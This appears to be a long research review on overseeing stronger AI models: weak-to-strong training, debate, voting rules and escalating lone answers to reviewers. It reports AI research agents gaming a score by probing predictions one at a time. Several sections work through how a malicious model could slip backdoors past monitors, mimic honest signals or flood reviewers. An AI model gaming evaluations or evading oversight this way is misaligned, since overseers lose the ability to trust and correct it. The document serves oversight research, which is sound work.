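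In one experiment, a student with 13 billion parameters answered 73.8% of general knowledge questions correctly before any training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised this to 74.7%, and training on labels that two weak supervisors agreed on raised it to 76.7%. With the trust function, which estimates correctness directly, it reached 80.9%, almost the same as the 81.2% from correct labels. Agreement was a useful filter for training data, but the trust function was much better.

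A high PGR can mean that the student was already good at the task. Here the supervisor was right only 43.1% of the time, so the student had a PGR of about 81% before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student, and by that measure the random weak labels recovered only 12%.

### Unfamiliar questions

Weak-to-strong training is less reliable when the supervisor has to label questions unlike those it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor of a much stronger vision model. On ordinary photographs, the supervisor was right 54.9% of the time and the student 66.8%, a PGR of about 61%. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corrupted photographs, which included blurred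 and noisy ones.

The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains only on examples where all of them agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without being told which one that was. On three sets of images from unfamiliar hospitals, cameras or years, RAVEN with three supervisors raised the average PGR from 1.8% to 16.1%. It did far better on product reviews by unfamiliar customers, where one student's PGR rose from 30% to 86%.

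When only one model can find an answer, the problem is often unlike any the supervisor has solved. In those cases, the supervisor's record on familiar questions is a poor guide to the quality of its labels.

Having the student improve the labels may not remove the errors either. In label refinement, the developer shows the strong student some of the weak supervisor's answers and asks it to write better ones, which become the training data. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyse this with a theoretical model in which the student has several ways of responding and must learn which one the developer wants. Because the weak examples are flawed, they don't fully identify the right way, and the student keeps some weight on the wrong ones. They prove that both refinement and direct training on weak labels can leave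 an error that no amount of data removes.

Somerstep and colleagues also tried to teach GPT-4o-mini to respond with a particular persona, using examples from weaker models. Direct training made its answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona. A third procedure separated GPT-4o-mini's ways of responding and picked the one closest to the weak examples. This preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. The researchers describe the general version of this procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

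### Automated research

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings. The supervisor and student were Qwen models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and the task was to predict which chatbot response people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

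One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, extracted a signal from the student's internals about which answer was better and gave very little weight to examples where that signal and the weak label disagreed. This is close to an agreement rule, but it does much less harm in training than in deployment, because a discarded training example is easy to replace with another that teaches the same task, while a discarded proof may be the only one.

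Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the model's preferences well enough, and note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

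The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions without limit and see the PGR each time, so some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. On code, agents ran the programs against tests and ignored the supervisor. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they found. But agents used a score based on correct answers to improve even their legitimate methods, and an overseer could not provide that score for unsolved problems.

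In later work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents trained models to avoid known faults such as deception and flattery. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released model on ten such faults. The study measured only those ten, so it provides little evidence about faults that nobody has thought to test for.

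### A student with other aims

The experiments with weak labels assume that the student is honest and that its remaining errors are unintentional. They are therefore better evidence about how to bring out a student's knowledge than about how to contain a malicious student.

Suppose a weak supervisor reviews 1,000 programs for security holes and judges 800 correctly, while the ceiling is 950. An honest student judges 920 correctly, for a PGR of 0.80. A dishonest student gives the same verdicts, except that it approves two programs with back doors that the supervisor had rejected, which lowers its PGR to 0.79. The supervisor sees both students overrule it on more than a hundred programs, usually correctly, and cannot identify the two with back doors among them.

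Methods that protect disagreement can also protect this behaviour. The confidence loss reinforces whichever answer the student already favours. Selective training is more vulnerable, because a dishonest student could claim to know an answer and have its own label replace the supervisor's. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that deception could make their classifier unreliable. The trust function selects labels using the supervisor's activity, not the student's, so the student cannot influence the selection. But a student could learn from all the selected labels and still behave differently on questions the supervisor cannot judge.

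Burns and colleagues hope to use well-trained students as reward models or safety classifiers to help align other systems. Such a student would be an imperfect checker, and they leave open whether a model trained against it would learn to exploit its errors. Developers can also improve the weak labels, for instance by giving the supervisor critiques or a debate to read.

A set of questions with known answers offers some protection, but detecting rare harm takes many more questions than measuring average accuracy. If the dishonest student approves a back door in two of every 1,000 programs, an overseer who thoroughly checks 100 randomly chosen programs has about an 18% chance of finding a back door. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 programs, and more if the student can recognise which ones the overseer will check.

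## Deciding split votes with judges, debate and trained classifiers

When models disagree and no checker can settle the question, an overseer can still look at the arguments. A model that disagrees with all the others may have found an error they missed, or it may be wrong itself.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the lone model is right. Three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 1,754 questions on science, mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Each model answered alone, then read the others' answers and could revise its own in two further rounds. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions (39.1%). The lone model was right on 175 of these (25.5%), close to the 30% for a lone voter in the earlier jury example.

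Majority voting was right on 74.3% of all questions. Someone who always knew which side to take would have reached 84.3%, the oracle accuracy.

### Learning when to reverse a vote

He and colleagues trained a classifier, Minority Sentinel, to decide when to side with the lone model. It uses 22 features of each debate:

- Ten describe how the models behaved, such as whether the lone model kept its answer throughout, whether each side introduced new arguments, and how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning.
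- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the models gave at the start.
- Eight come from another language model, GPT-4o, which read the debate without knowing the correct answer. It noted, for example, whether the lone model had found a logical error, and it scored each side's reasoning from 1 to 5.

The classifier combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It estimates the probability that the lone model is right and reverses the vote if that probability is above a threshold. He and colleagues tested it only on questions it had not trained on.

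It reversed 48 votes, 39 of them (81.2%) correctly. The reversals raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The other 136 correct lone answers stayed outvoted.

| Method | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone model | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
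| Minority Sentinel without GPT-4o's eight features | 32 | 7 | +1.4 points |

GPT-4o rescued more correct answers than the classifier did, but it made the results worse because only 42.7% of its reversals were right. That is better than reversing votes at random, but if one of the two sides is always right, reversals improve the results only when more than half of them are right.

He et al. attribute GPT-4o's worse performance to blind spots it shares with the debating models. This is plausible, given how often models make the same mistakes, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause because the classifier, unlike GPT-4o, had learned from hundreds of split votes with known answers and had a threshold that made it cautious.

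Language models also tend to be lenient judges. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to judge AI feedback on faulty programs that high-school students had written. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a lone answer had a 25.5% chance of being right, approval from such a judge would raise that chance only to about 30%. Rejecting any feedback that at least four of the 14 models objected to worked better than a majority vote, but it caught only 31% of the invalid feedback.

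Newer judges may do better. In *PoTRE* (2026), a language model compares the candidate answers and writes a final one. This method recovered between 22% and 41% of the correct answers that wrong ones had outvoted. But a recovery rate alone can't show whether a method helps, since GPT-4o recovered 40% in He and colleagues' experiment and still lowered accuracy.

Minority Sentinel is not fully independent of language models because it uses eight features from GPT-4o, but the table shows that it kept most of its gain without those features. A more serious concern is that He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the six tests, picking the one that gave the best result on the same predictions they then scored. The best single threshold for all six tests gave a gain of 1.1 points. One test had only 33 splits, and they acknowledge that some of the gains may come from lucky thresholds.

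### Comparing arguments where they diverge

A judge who reads several long arguments may be swayed by their style or length. AgentAuditor, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, looks only at the points where the arguments diverge:

1. Divide each model's argument into short steps.
2. Merge steps that mean roughly the same thing, so that the arguments form a tree that branches wherever they differ.
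3. At each branching point, show an auditor model the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, and have it choose the better branch.
4. Follow the chosen branches to an answer.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has eight, so they need three of each. One model added the two kinds of slices together before calculating the number of pizzas, and another counted a seventh person. Both arguments read smoothly, but the auditor could find each mistake by comparing a few steps.

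Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on problems with known answers. They included cases where the majority was right and cases where it was wrong, so that the auditor could not succeed by always siding with the majority. The table shows how often each method chose the correct answer on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (AMC).

| Problems | Majority vote | Language model as judge | Language model solves the problem again | AgentAuditor |
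|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, majority right | 100% | 89.60% | 76.87% | 97.28% |
| GSM8K, only a minority right | 0% | 6.70% | 34.65% | 65.35% |
| AMC, majority right | 100% | 83.33% | 75.00% | 91.67% |
| AMC, only a minority right | 0% | 72.73% | 3.64% | 81.82% |

Whether AgentAuditor beats voting depends on how often the majority is right and how often only a minority is. On GSM8K, it got 2.72% of the questions that the majority answered correctly wrong, and 65.35% of those that only a minority answered correctly right. It therefore beats voting if there is at least one question that only a minority got right for every 24 that the majority got right. On AMC, it needs about one for every ten. The AMC figures may rest on very few questions, since every score on those that the majority got right is a multiple of 1/12.

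AgentAuditor was less reliable on TriviaQA, a set of open questions about general knowledge. Only 38.8% of its reversals there produced a correct answer. Accuracy still rose by 3.5 points, which was possible because about half of the reversals only replaced one wrong answer with another. In 76% of the cases where voting failed on TriviaQA, none of the three models had the right answer, so no judge could have picked it.

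An overseer can also train a model to read all the candidate solutions and write a final one. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, the 1.7-billion-parameter AggLM, on about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. On AIME 2025, a difficult competition for high-school students, AggLM was right 50.0% of the time after reading eight solutions from a model of its own size. The most common answer was right 45.9% of the time, and at least one of the eight solutions was right 61.4% of the time.

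AggLM also beat voting when the solutions came from a stronger model with 8 billion parameters, raising accuracy on one competition from 44.6% to 53.0%. A weaker model can therefore sometimes pick out or repair a stronger model's answer. Training only on cases where the most common answer was wrong gave 46.1% on AIME 2025, barely better than voting, while mixing in cases where it was right gave 50.0%.

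All eight solutions came from the same model, so a correct minority solution was one that this model finds only occasionally. The experiment doesn't show whether AggLM could recognise a proof that only a much stronger model can write. AggLM can also combine solutions into a new answer that none of the candidates gave, which then needs its own check.

### Debate before a weaker judge

The models in these experiments only had to answer correctly, whereas models in a debate try to win. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two strong models argue for different answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a weaker judge decides which model is right. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge could choose correctly even when both debaters are more capable than the judge.

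Suppose a model gives a total for 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to read only one. The judge asks the model for the totals of the first 512 and the last 512. If the overall total is false, at least one of these must be false too, or they will not add up to it. A critic points to a false one, and the model has to split that half in two and give a total for each part. After ten rounds, only one receipt is in dispute, and the judge reads it.

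This works only if the critic can tell which half is wrong. If no other model can follow a long proof, the others may also be unable to find a flaw in it. A second copy of the strong model could act as the critic, as in most recent experiments.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and also played the critic, and the weaker one judged whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

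In three of the five pairs, a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally, and the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In one pair, the debater could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5%, so a judge can benefit even when it is much weaker than the debater.

Debate had no effect in the other two pairs. Elasky and colleagues found that, to succeed, debate needs a critic that is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an overseer can test both conditions before relying on debate.

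Debate may be more useful in training. When an AI judge supplies the rewards, a model often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

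In early runs, however, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that this can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, and the flaw in a long proof may well be subtle.

People also benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between true and false statements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. About half began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single model that argued for one side did not help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

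These are real improvements, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% people would get by guessing. The results for AI judges were mixed. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that debaters should be free to change their minds. In their method, two models look for the specific point they disagree on, and either can adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then reads the discussion. On difficult expert-level questions, the judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. The method requires models that argue in good faith, and it is particularly risky for lone answers because the model that is right may be the one that gives in.

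### Models that give in to the group

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. In 13.3% of trials, the model switched from the answer it had reached alone to the wrong one. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate fell to 6.7%.

The rate also rose to 16.7% when Soffer and colleagues described the peers as members of the model's own group, and fell to 7.6% when they described them as members of another group. Adding one peer who gave the correct answer didn't reliably help. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the correct peer from another, the rate rose to 21.4%. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, a single correct peer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

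Carro and colleagues saw a similar problem when AI judges discussed their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up correct answers less often (11.1%) and corrected wrong ones more often (27.8%).

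An overseer who looks only at the final vote may therefore miss some correct lone answers. The figures for Minority Sentinel count splits after two rounds of discussion, so the 175 also leave out any right answer that a model gave at first and then dropped. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting independent answers before the models see one another's, and keeping a record of those answers would take almost no extra work.

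Discussion can also help a correct minority persuade the others. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) tests this with groups of five models, some of which had instructions recommending the same wrong answer. The models took turns adding at most 100 tokens at a time to a shared solution, so a model without those instructions could correct a mistake before the others built on it. The group wrote five solutions this way, then voted on their answers.

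This was on average 25.1 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary vote when three or four of the five models had the misleading instructions. With three misled copies of Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on one set of algebra problems rose from 11.1% to 68.5%. When only one or two models were misled, average accuracy hardly changed, although accuracy fell by 17 points in one case.

*The Consensus Trap* also proves that no rule for counting final answers could do the same if it treats all models and all answers alike. Suppose three honest models give the right answer and two misled ones give the same wrong answer. A rule that is right more than half the time in this case must favour the answer with three votes. If a third model is misled, the wrong answer has three votes, and the rule must favour it just as strongly. To do better, the overseer needs other information, such as the models' reasoning.

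### Answers that are more popular than expected

Overseers can also ask models to predict one another's answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

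Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65 say yes, and on average they predict that 80% of the group will agree. The 35 who say no know the right answer, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction is therefore about 78% yes and 22% no. Because 35% actually said no, more than predicted, the rule correctly picks "no".

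To see why this can work, let a be the share of people who would say no if "no" were correct, and b the share who would say no if it were wrong. People are more likely to give an answer when it is true, so a is larger than b. Someone who thinks "no" has probability q of being correct should predict a share of

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,b.$$

Anyone who is uncertain would predict a share between b and a. If "no" is correct, the actual share is a, which is higher than they would predict, whether or not a is above one half. The argument assumes that people know a and b and that the group is large enough for the actual share to be close to one of them.

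In principle, the rule can recover an answer that only one member gives. On a yes-or-no question, one vote among n is a share of 1/n, so the rule picks the lone answer whenever the members' predictions of its share add up to less than 100%. Suppose four models say no and each predicts that 10% of the group will say yes. The fifth says yes and predicts 20%. The predictions add up to 60%, so the rule picks yes. If the fifth model had predicted 80%, the total would have been 120% and the rule would have picked no.

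The rule therefore favours a lone model that knows its answer is unusual. A model that has noticed a trap may know this, but so may one with an eccentric, mistaken view. On open-ended problems, the other models may not have thought of the lone answer, and so predict that it will get no votes. The rule would then pick almost any lone answer, right or wrong. It depends on how many similar models would give the same answer, and a single vote in a small group is too little evidence to estimate that.

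### When the lone model is malicious

A malicious model could easily win under the surprisingly popular rule. Because the other models will not give its answer, it can predict a low share for that answer.

A dishonest model could also imitate the signs Minority Sentinel checks for by keeping its answer in every round, adding a new argument each time and claiming to find an error in the majority's reasoning. Some honest models already do this by accident. He et al. found that in six of the nine wrong reversals, the lone model behaved much like one that was right.

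The figures from that experiment give a rough estimate of what deliberate imitation could do. The classifier picked the lone model's answer in 22.3% of the cases where it was right and 1.8% of those where it was wrong. If a tenth of the wrong models had learned to imitate right ones, and so were picked 22.3% of the time, the share of reversals that were correct would fall from 81% to about 67%. If all of them had, it would fall to 25.5%, no better than reversing votes at random.

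AgentAuditor and AggLM also learned from problems with known answers and from models that were trying to solve them. Yang and colleagues warn that structured auditing can make a decision look more reliable than it is, and that wrong evidence may be hard to detect if each step seems plausible. A malicious model could write its argument so that every branching point looks sound to an auditor that sees only a few steps at a time.

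The misled models in *The Consensus Trap* followed one fixed instruction and often accepted corrections, so they were not malicious in this sense. A model with its own aims could ignore corrections, and taking turns would let it write part of the solution that the overseer releases.

Debate is designed for models that may lie, but it needs a critic that will expose the lie. If the critic is another copy of a malicious model, it may criticise minor faults and not mention a back door. Training could discourage this by rewarding the critic whenever it convinces the judge of a real flaw. Kenton and colleagues found that training under debate overcame instructions to misbehave. This is encouraging, but an instruction in a prompt may be much easier to overcome than an aim that the model hides during training. Jiang and colleagues consider both debate and their own method vulnerable to a fundamentally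 dishonest model.

Even a perfect judge of correctness would not find hidden harm in a correct answer. If a lone model wins a debate about whether its program works, the judge learns almost nothing about what else the program does.

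## When to send a lone answer to further checks

The consensus sampling algorithm of Kalai and colleagues abstains if it releases nothing in R rounds. An overseer could instead keep the answers that failed the agreement rule and escalate some of them to a proof checker, a trusted model or a human reviewer. Escalation can recover correct answers, but it costs money, takes reviewers' time and will sometimes release an answer that the agreement rule had rightly blocked.

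### A procedure for escalation

Engineers have long had methods for testing the output of a single program, and computer scientists have studied when an AI system should pass a question to a human expert. No published proposal appears to combine these ideas into a full procedure for lone answers from a group of models. The steps below are a synthesis:

1. The agreement rule withholds an answer. The system records which model gave it and what the other models answered.
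2. The system sorts the answer by what a check could establish about it, and by how much damage it could do if it contained something hidden.
3. The cheapest suitable check runs. If the answer could do serious damage, a separate check for harm follows.
4. The overseer releases the answer, has a trusted model rebuild it, holds it until better evidence arrives, or discards it.

The sorting should not rely on the model's own description of its answer, because a malicious model would describe a dangerous answer as harmless. The table gives some examples.

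| Lone answer | Available check | Possible hidden harm | What the overseer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prime factors of a large number | Multiplication and a test that each is prime | Almost none | Release it |
| A formal proof | Proof checker | Some, in the text of the proof | Release the verdict and hold the proof |
| A program for a company's servers | Test suite | Severe | Have a trusted model rebuild it |
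| A design for a new molecule | Laboratory test | Possibly severe | Hold it until specialists have assessed the danger |
| Advice on a company's strategy | None that is quick | Hard to judge | Discard it |

The overseer can release an answer on hold later if a second model finds it or someone develops a better checker.

### Deciding whether to check

Discarding every lone answer gains nothing and loses nothing, so escalation is worthwhile if its expected gain is above zero. Suppose a batch contains $n_c$ correct and harmless answers, $n_w$ wrong ones and $n_h$ harmful ones, and the check passes shares t, f and m of them. The gain is

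$$G = v\,t\,n_c - \ell\,f\,n_w - c\,(n_c+n_w+n_h) - H\,m\,n_h,$$

where v is the value of releasing a correct answer, ℓ is the cost of releasing a wrong one, c is the cost of a check and H is the cost of releasing a harmful answer.

In an example set of 1,000 lone answers, 250 are correct and harmless, 749 are wrong and one is harmful. A correct answer adds 1 point to the score, a wrong one subtracts 1 and each check subtracts 0.05. The check tests only correctness. It passes 90% of the correct answers, 5% of the wrong ones and 90% of the harmful ones, since a harmful answer may be correct.

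The overseer then releases 225 correct answers and about 37 wrong ones, and the checks count as a loss of 50. Before counting harm from the harmful answer, the gain is 225 − 37.45 − 50, or about 137.6. The harmful answer gets through 90% of the time, so discarding everything is better if its harm would exceed about 153.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain before harm | Discarding is better if a harmful answer costs more than |
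|---|---|---|
| Original example | 137.6 | 153 |
| The check passes 1% of wrong answers | 167.5 | 186 |
| The check passes 30% of wrong answers | −49.7 | Always better |
| A check costs 0.20 | −12.5 | Always better |
| Only 50 answers are correct and 949 are wrong | −52.5 | Always better |
| Ten answers are harmful and 740 are wrong | 138.0 | 15 |

Correct answers are rarer on very hard problems, but each may be worth more. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the checks would be justified only if the gain from a correct answer were more than about 11 times the loss from a wrong one. A proof of a famous conjecture could easily be worth that much.

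A second check, aimed at harm, can make escalation worthwhile when the stakes are higher. Suppose this check subtracts 0.10 from the gain for each answer that passed the first check. It passes 90% of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones, but only 10% of the harmful ones. The gain before subtracting harm falls to about 88.7. The second check is worth adding if the loss from a harmful answer would be more than about 60, and using both checks is better than discarding every answer if that loss would be less than about 986.

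The number of harmful answers is the hardest input to estimate. Even if an overseer had thoroughly inspected 1,000 earlier lone answers and found nothing harmful, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. At that rate, the limit of 153 in the original example would fall to about 51. A malicious model could also behave well for years until it could do the most damage, so its record may be a poor guide to its next answer.

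For answers that could do catastrophic damage, an overseer should therefore not rely on an estimated average. It is safer to limit what the answer can do, for example by releasing only a verdict or running a program on an isolated machine. This lowers H directly, without guessing how often models are malicious.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Selective prediction is the study of when a system should decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper in which Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases.

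A selective predictor has one part that answers and another that decides whether to release the answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines its two main measures as coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the average loss on those questions. Coverage is the same as yield, and if every error counts as 1, selective risk is one minus trust.

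*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines the two in a single score. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns zero, so the average score is

$$U = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{risk} - \tau).$$

A system that answers half of the questions and gets 20% of those wrong scores 0.15 when τ is 0.5. When τ is 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a correct one, so the same system scores −0.05 and would score higher by abstaining on every question.

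The result depends on how well the system can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on science questions. At a 10% error rate, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions when its average probability for each answer decided what to release, but 46.3% when it checked its own answers. Self-checking helped much less on a test built around common misconceptions.

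Learning to defer adds someone who can take over the rejected cases, usually a human expert. The closest published method to the escalation procedure comes from Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, although it compares repeated samples from one model, not answers from several. The model answers each question 20 times. The system then either releases the most common answer or puts the question in a queue for an expert, according to this rule:

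$$\text{defer if}\quad c_e\,(1-h) > M(b).$$

Here $c_e$ is the penalty for an error, h is the accuracy of answers with that level of agreement, and M(b) is the penalty for adding a question to a queue of b questions, including the delay this causes for later ones. In the main experiments, the penalties were 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round that a question waited. With the expert speed that the researchers assumed, it is never worth deferring an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, and that limit falls as the queue grows.

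Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on one test, a set of medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers matched, they were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for a smaller one. At lower levels of agreement, accuracy barely changed with the number of matching answers.

The system therefore has to learn each level's accuracy from the experts, but it gets the correct answer only for questions it defers. If the first few answers of some kind that experts review happen to be correct, the system may stop deferring that kind and never correct its overestimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy until enough reviews have come in. On the medical questions, a system that treated 80% agreement as 80% accuracy had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best version of their method.

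An overseer who discards every lone answer never learns how many were right. Checking a random sample would help estimate that number. If 25 of 100 randomly chosen lone answers are correct, the true share is probably between 17% and 34%, which is precise enough for a first use of the decision rule. The sample should include the kinds of answer that the overseer normally discards.

The method assumes that the experts are always right and that the system releases the model's answer without review when the queue is full. Both assumptions would be dangerous if a model might be malicious. If a lone answer could do harm and the queue is full, the overseer should hold the answer until it can be reviewed or discard it.

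### When reviewers cannot keep up

Human review is often the only suitable check, and AI can produce work much faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

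Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated reviewers took over much of the work and covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

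The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but He and colleagues note that this measure would miss many defects. It would also miss a deliberate security hole if developers didn't notice it, since they would have no reason to reverse the change.

Open-source projects show a similar decline among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of those from people who run fleets of AI agents. The rate for this second category was only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

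Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. The paper's system was trained to consider the expert's workload when deciding which cases to defer to the expert, and it was more accurate than methods that assume constant performance. The experts in the tests were simulated, with accuracy that rose briefly and then fell, so the size of the benefit for real reviewers is unknown.

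A malicious model could exploit these checks by overloading reviewers with harmless lone answers, which are easy to produce because any strange answer that no other model gives counts as one. Suppose a careful reviewer passes 10% of harmful answers and a hurried one passes 50%. If the model submits one harmful answer among 900 harmless ones and the reviewers speed up to clear the queue, the harmful answer becomes five times as likely to get through.

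An overseer can prevent this by fixing the number of reviews and the time for each. If reviewers take a random 100 of 1,000 answers, check them carefully and discard the rest, the harmful answer has only a 1% chance of release. The flood then hurts the model that caused it, but it also crowds out other models' correct answers in the same queue. A separate quota for each model would protect those answers. A model could still use its quota to submit a harmful answer, so each review has to be thorough.

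It is harder to notice when reviewers approve answers out of habit. If only one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer may go months without seeing one, and a reviewer who approves everything will be right almost every time. An overseer can measure reviewers' attention by adding answers with known faults to the queue. If reviewers pass 40 out of 100 planted answers, their approval is much weaker evidence than it seems, and the overseer can use that 40% miss rate in the decision rule. The planted faults will resemble harms that someone has already thought of, so reviewers may miss a clever new attack even more often.

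### Software that votes and software that tests

Engineers faced a similar choice decades ago, when they wanted critical software to keep working despite programming mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a vote decides the output. In a recovery block, the system tests one program's output and turns to another program only if the test fails. Brian Randell proposed recovery blocks in 1975 to cope with remaining design errors as well as hardware failures (*System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, reprinted as Randell, 1978).

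*The Importance, Design and Implementation of a Middleware for Networked Control Systems* (2009) describes how a recovery block works:

1. Save the current state of the system.
2. Run the main program and apply an acceptance test to its result.
3. If the result passes, use it.
4. If not, restore the saved state and try the next program. If every program fails the test, the block reports a failure.

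A recovery block can use a correct answer that only one program would give, while a vote would discard it. But a recovery block needs a good acceptance test for each application, while one voting procedure works for almost anything. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) points out that the two methods become the same if the acceptance test is itself a vote.

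Restoring the saved state can undo a wrong calculation, but it can't recall an email the program has sent or make a leaked password secret again. An overseer who copies this design should therefore run the acceptance test before a lone answer can affect anything outside the system.

Voting works as well as the theory predicts only if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

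Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding.

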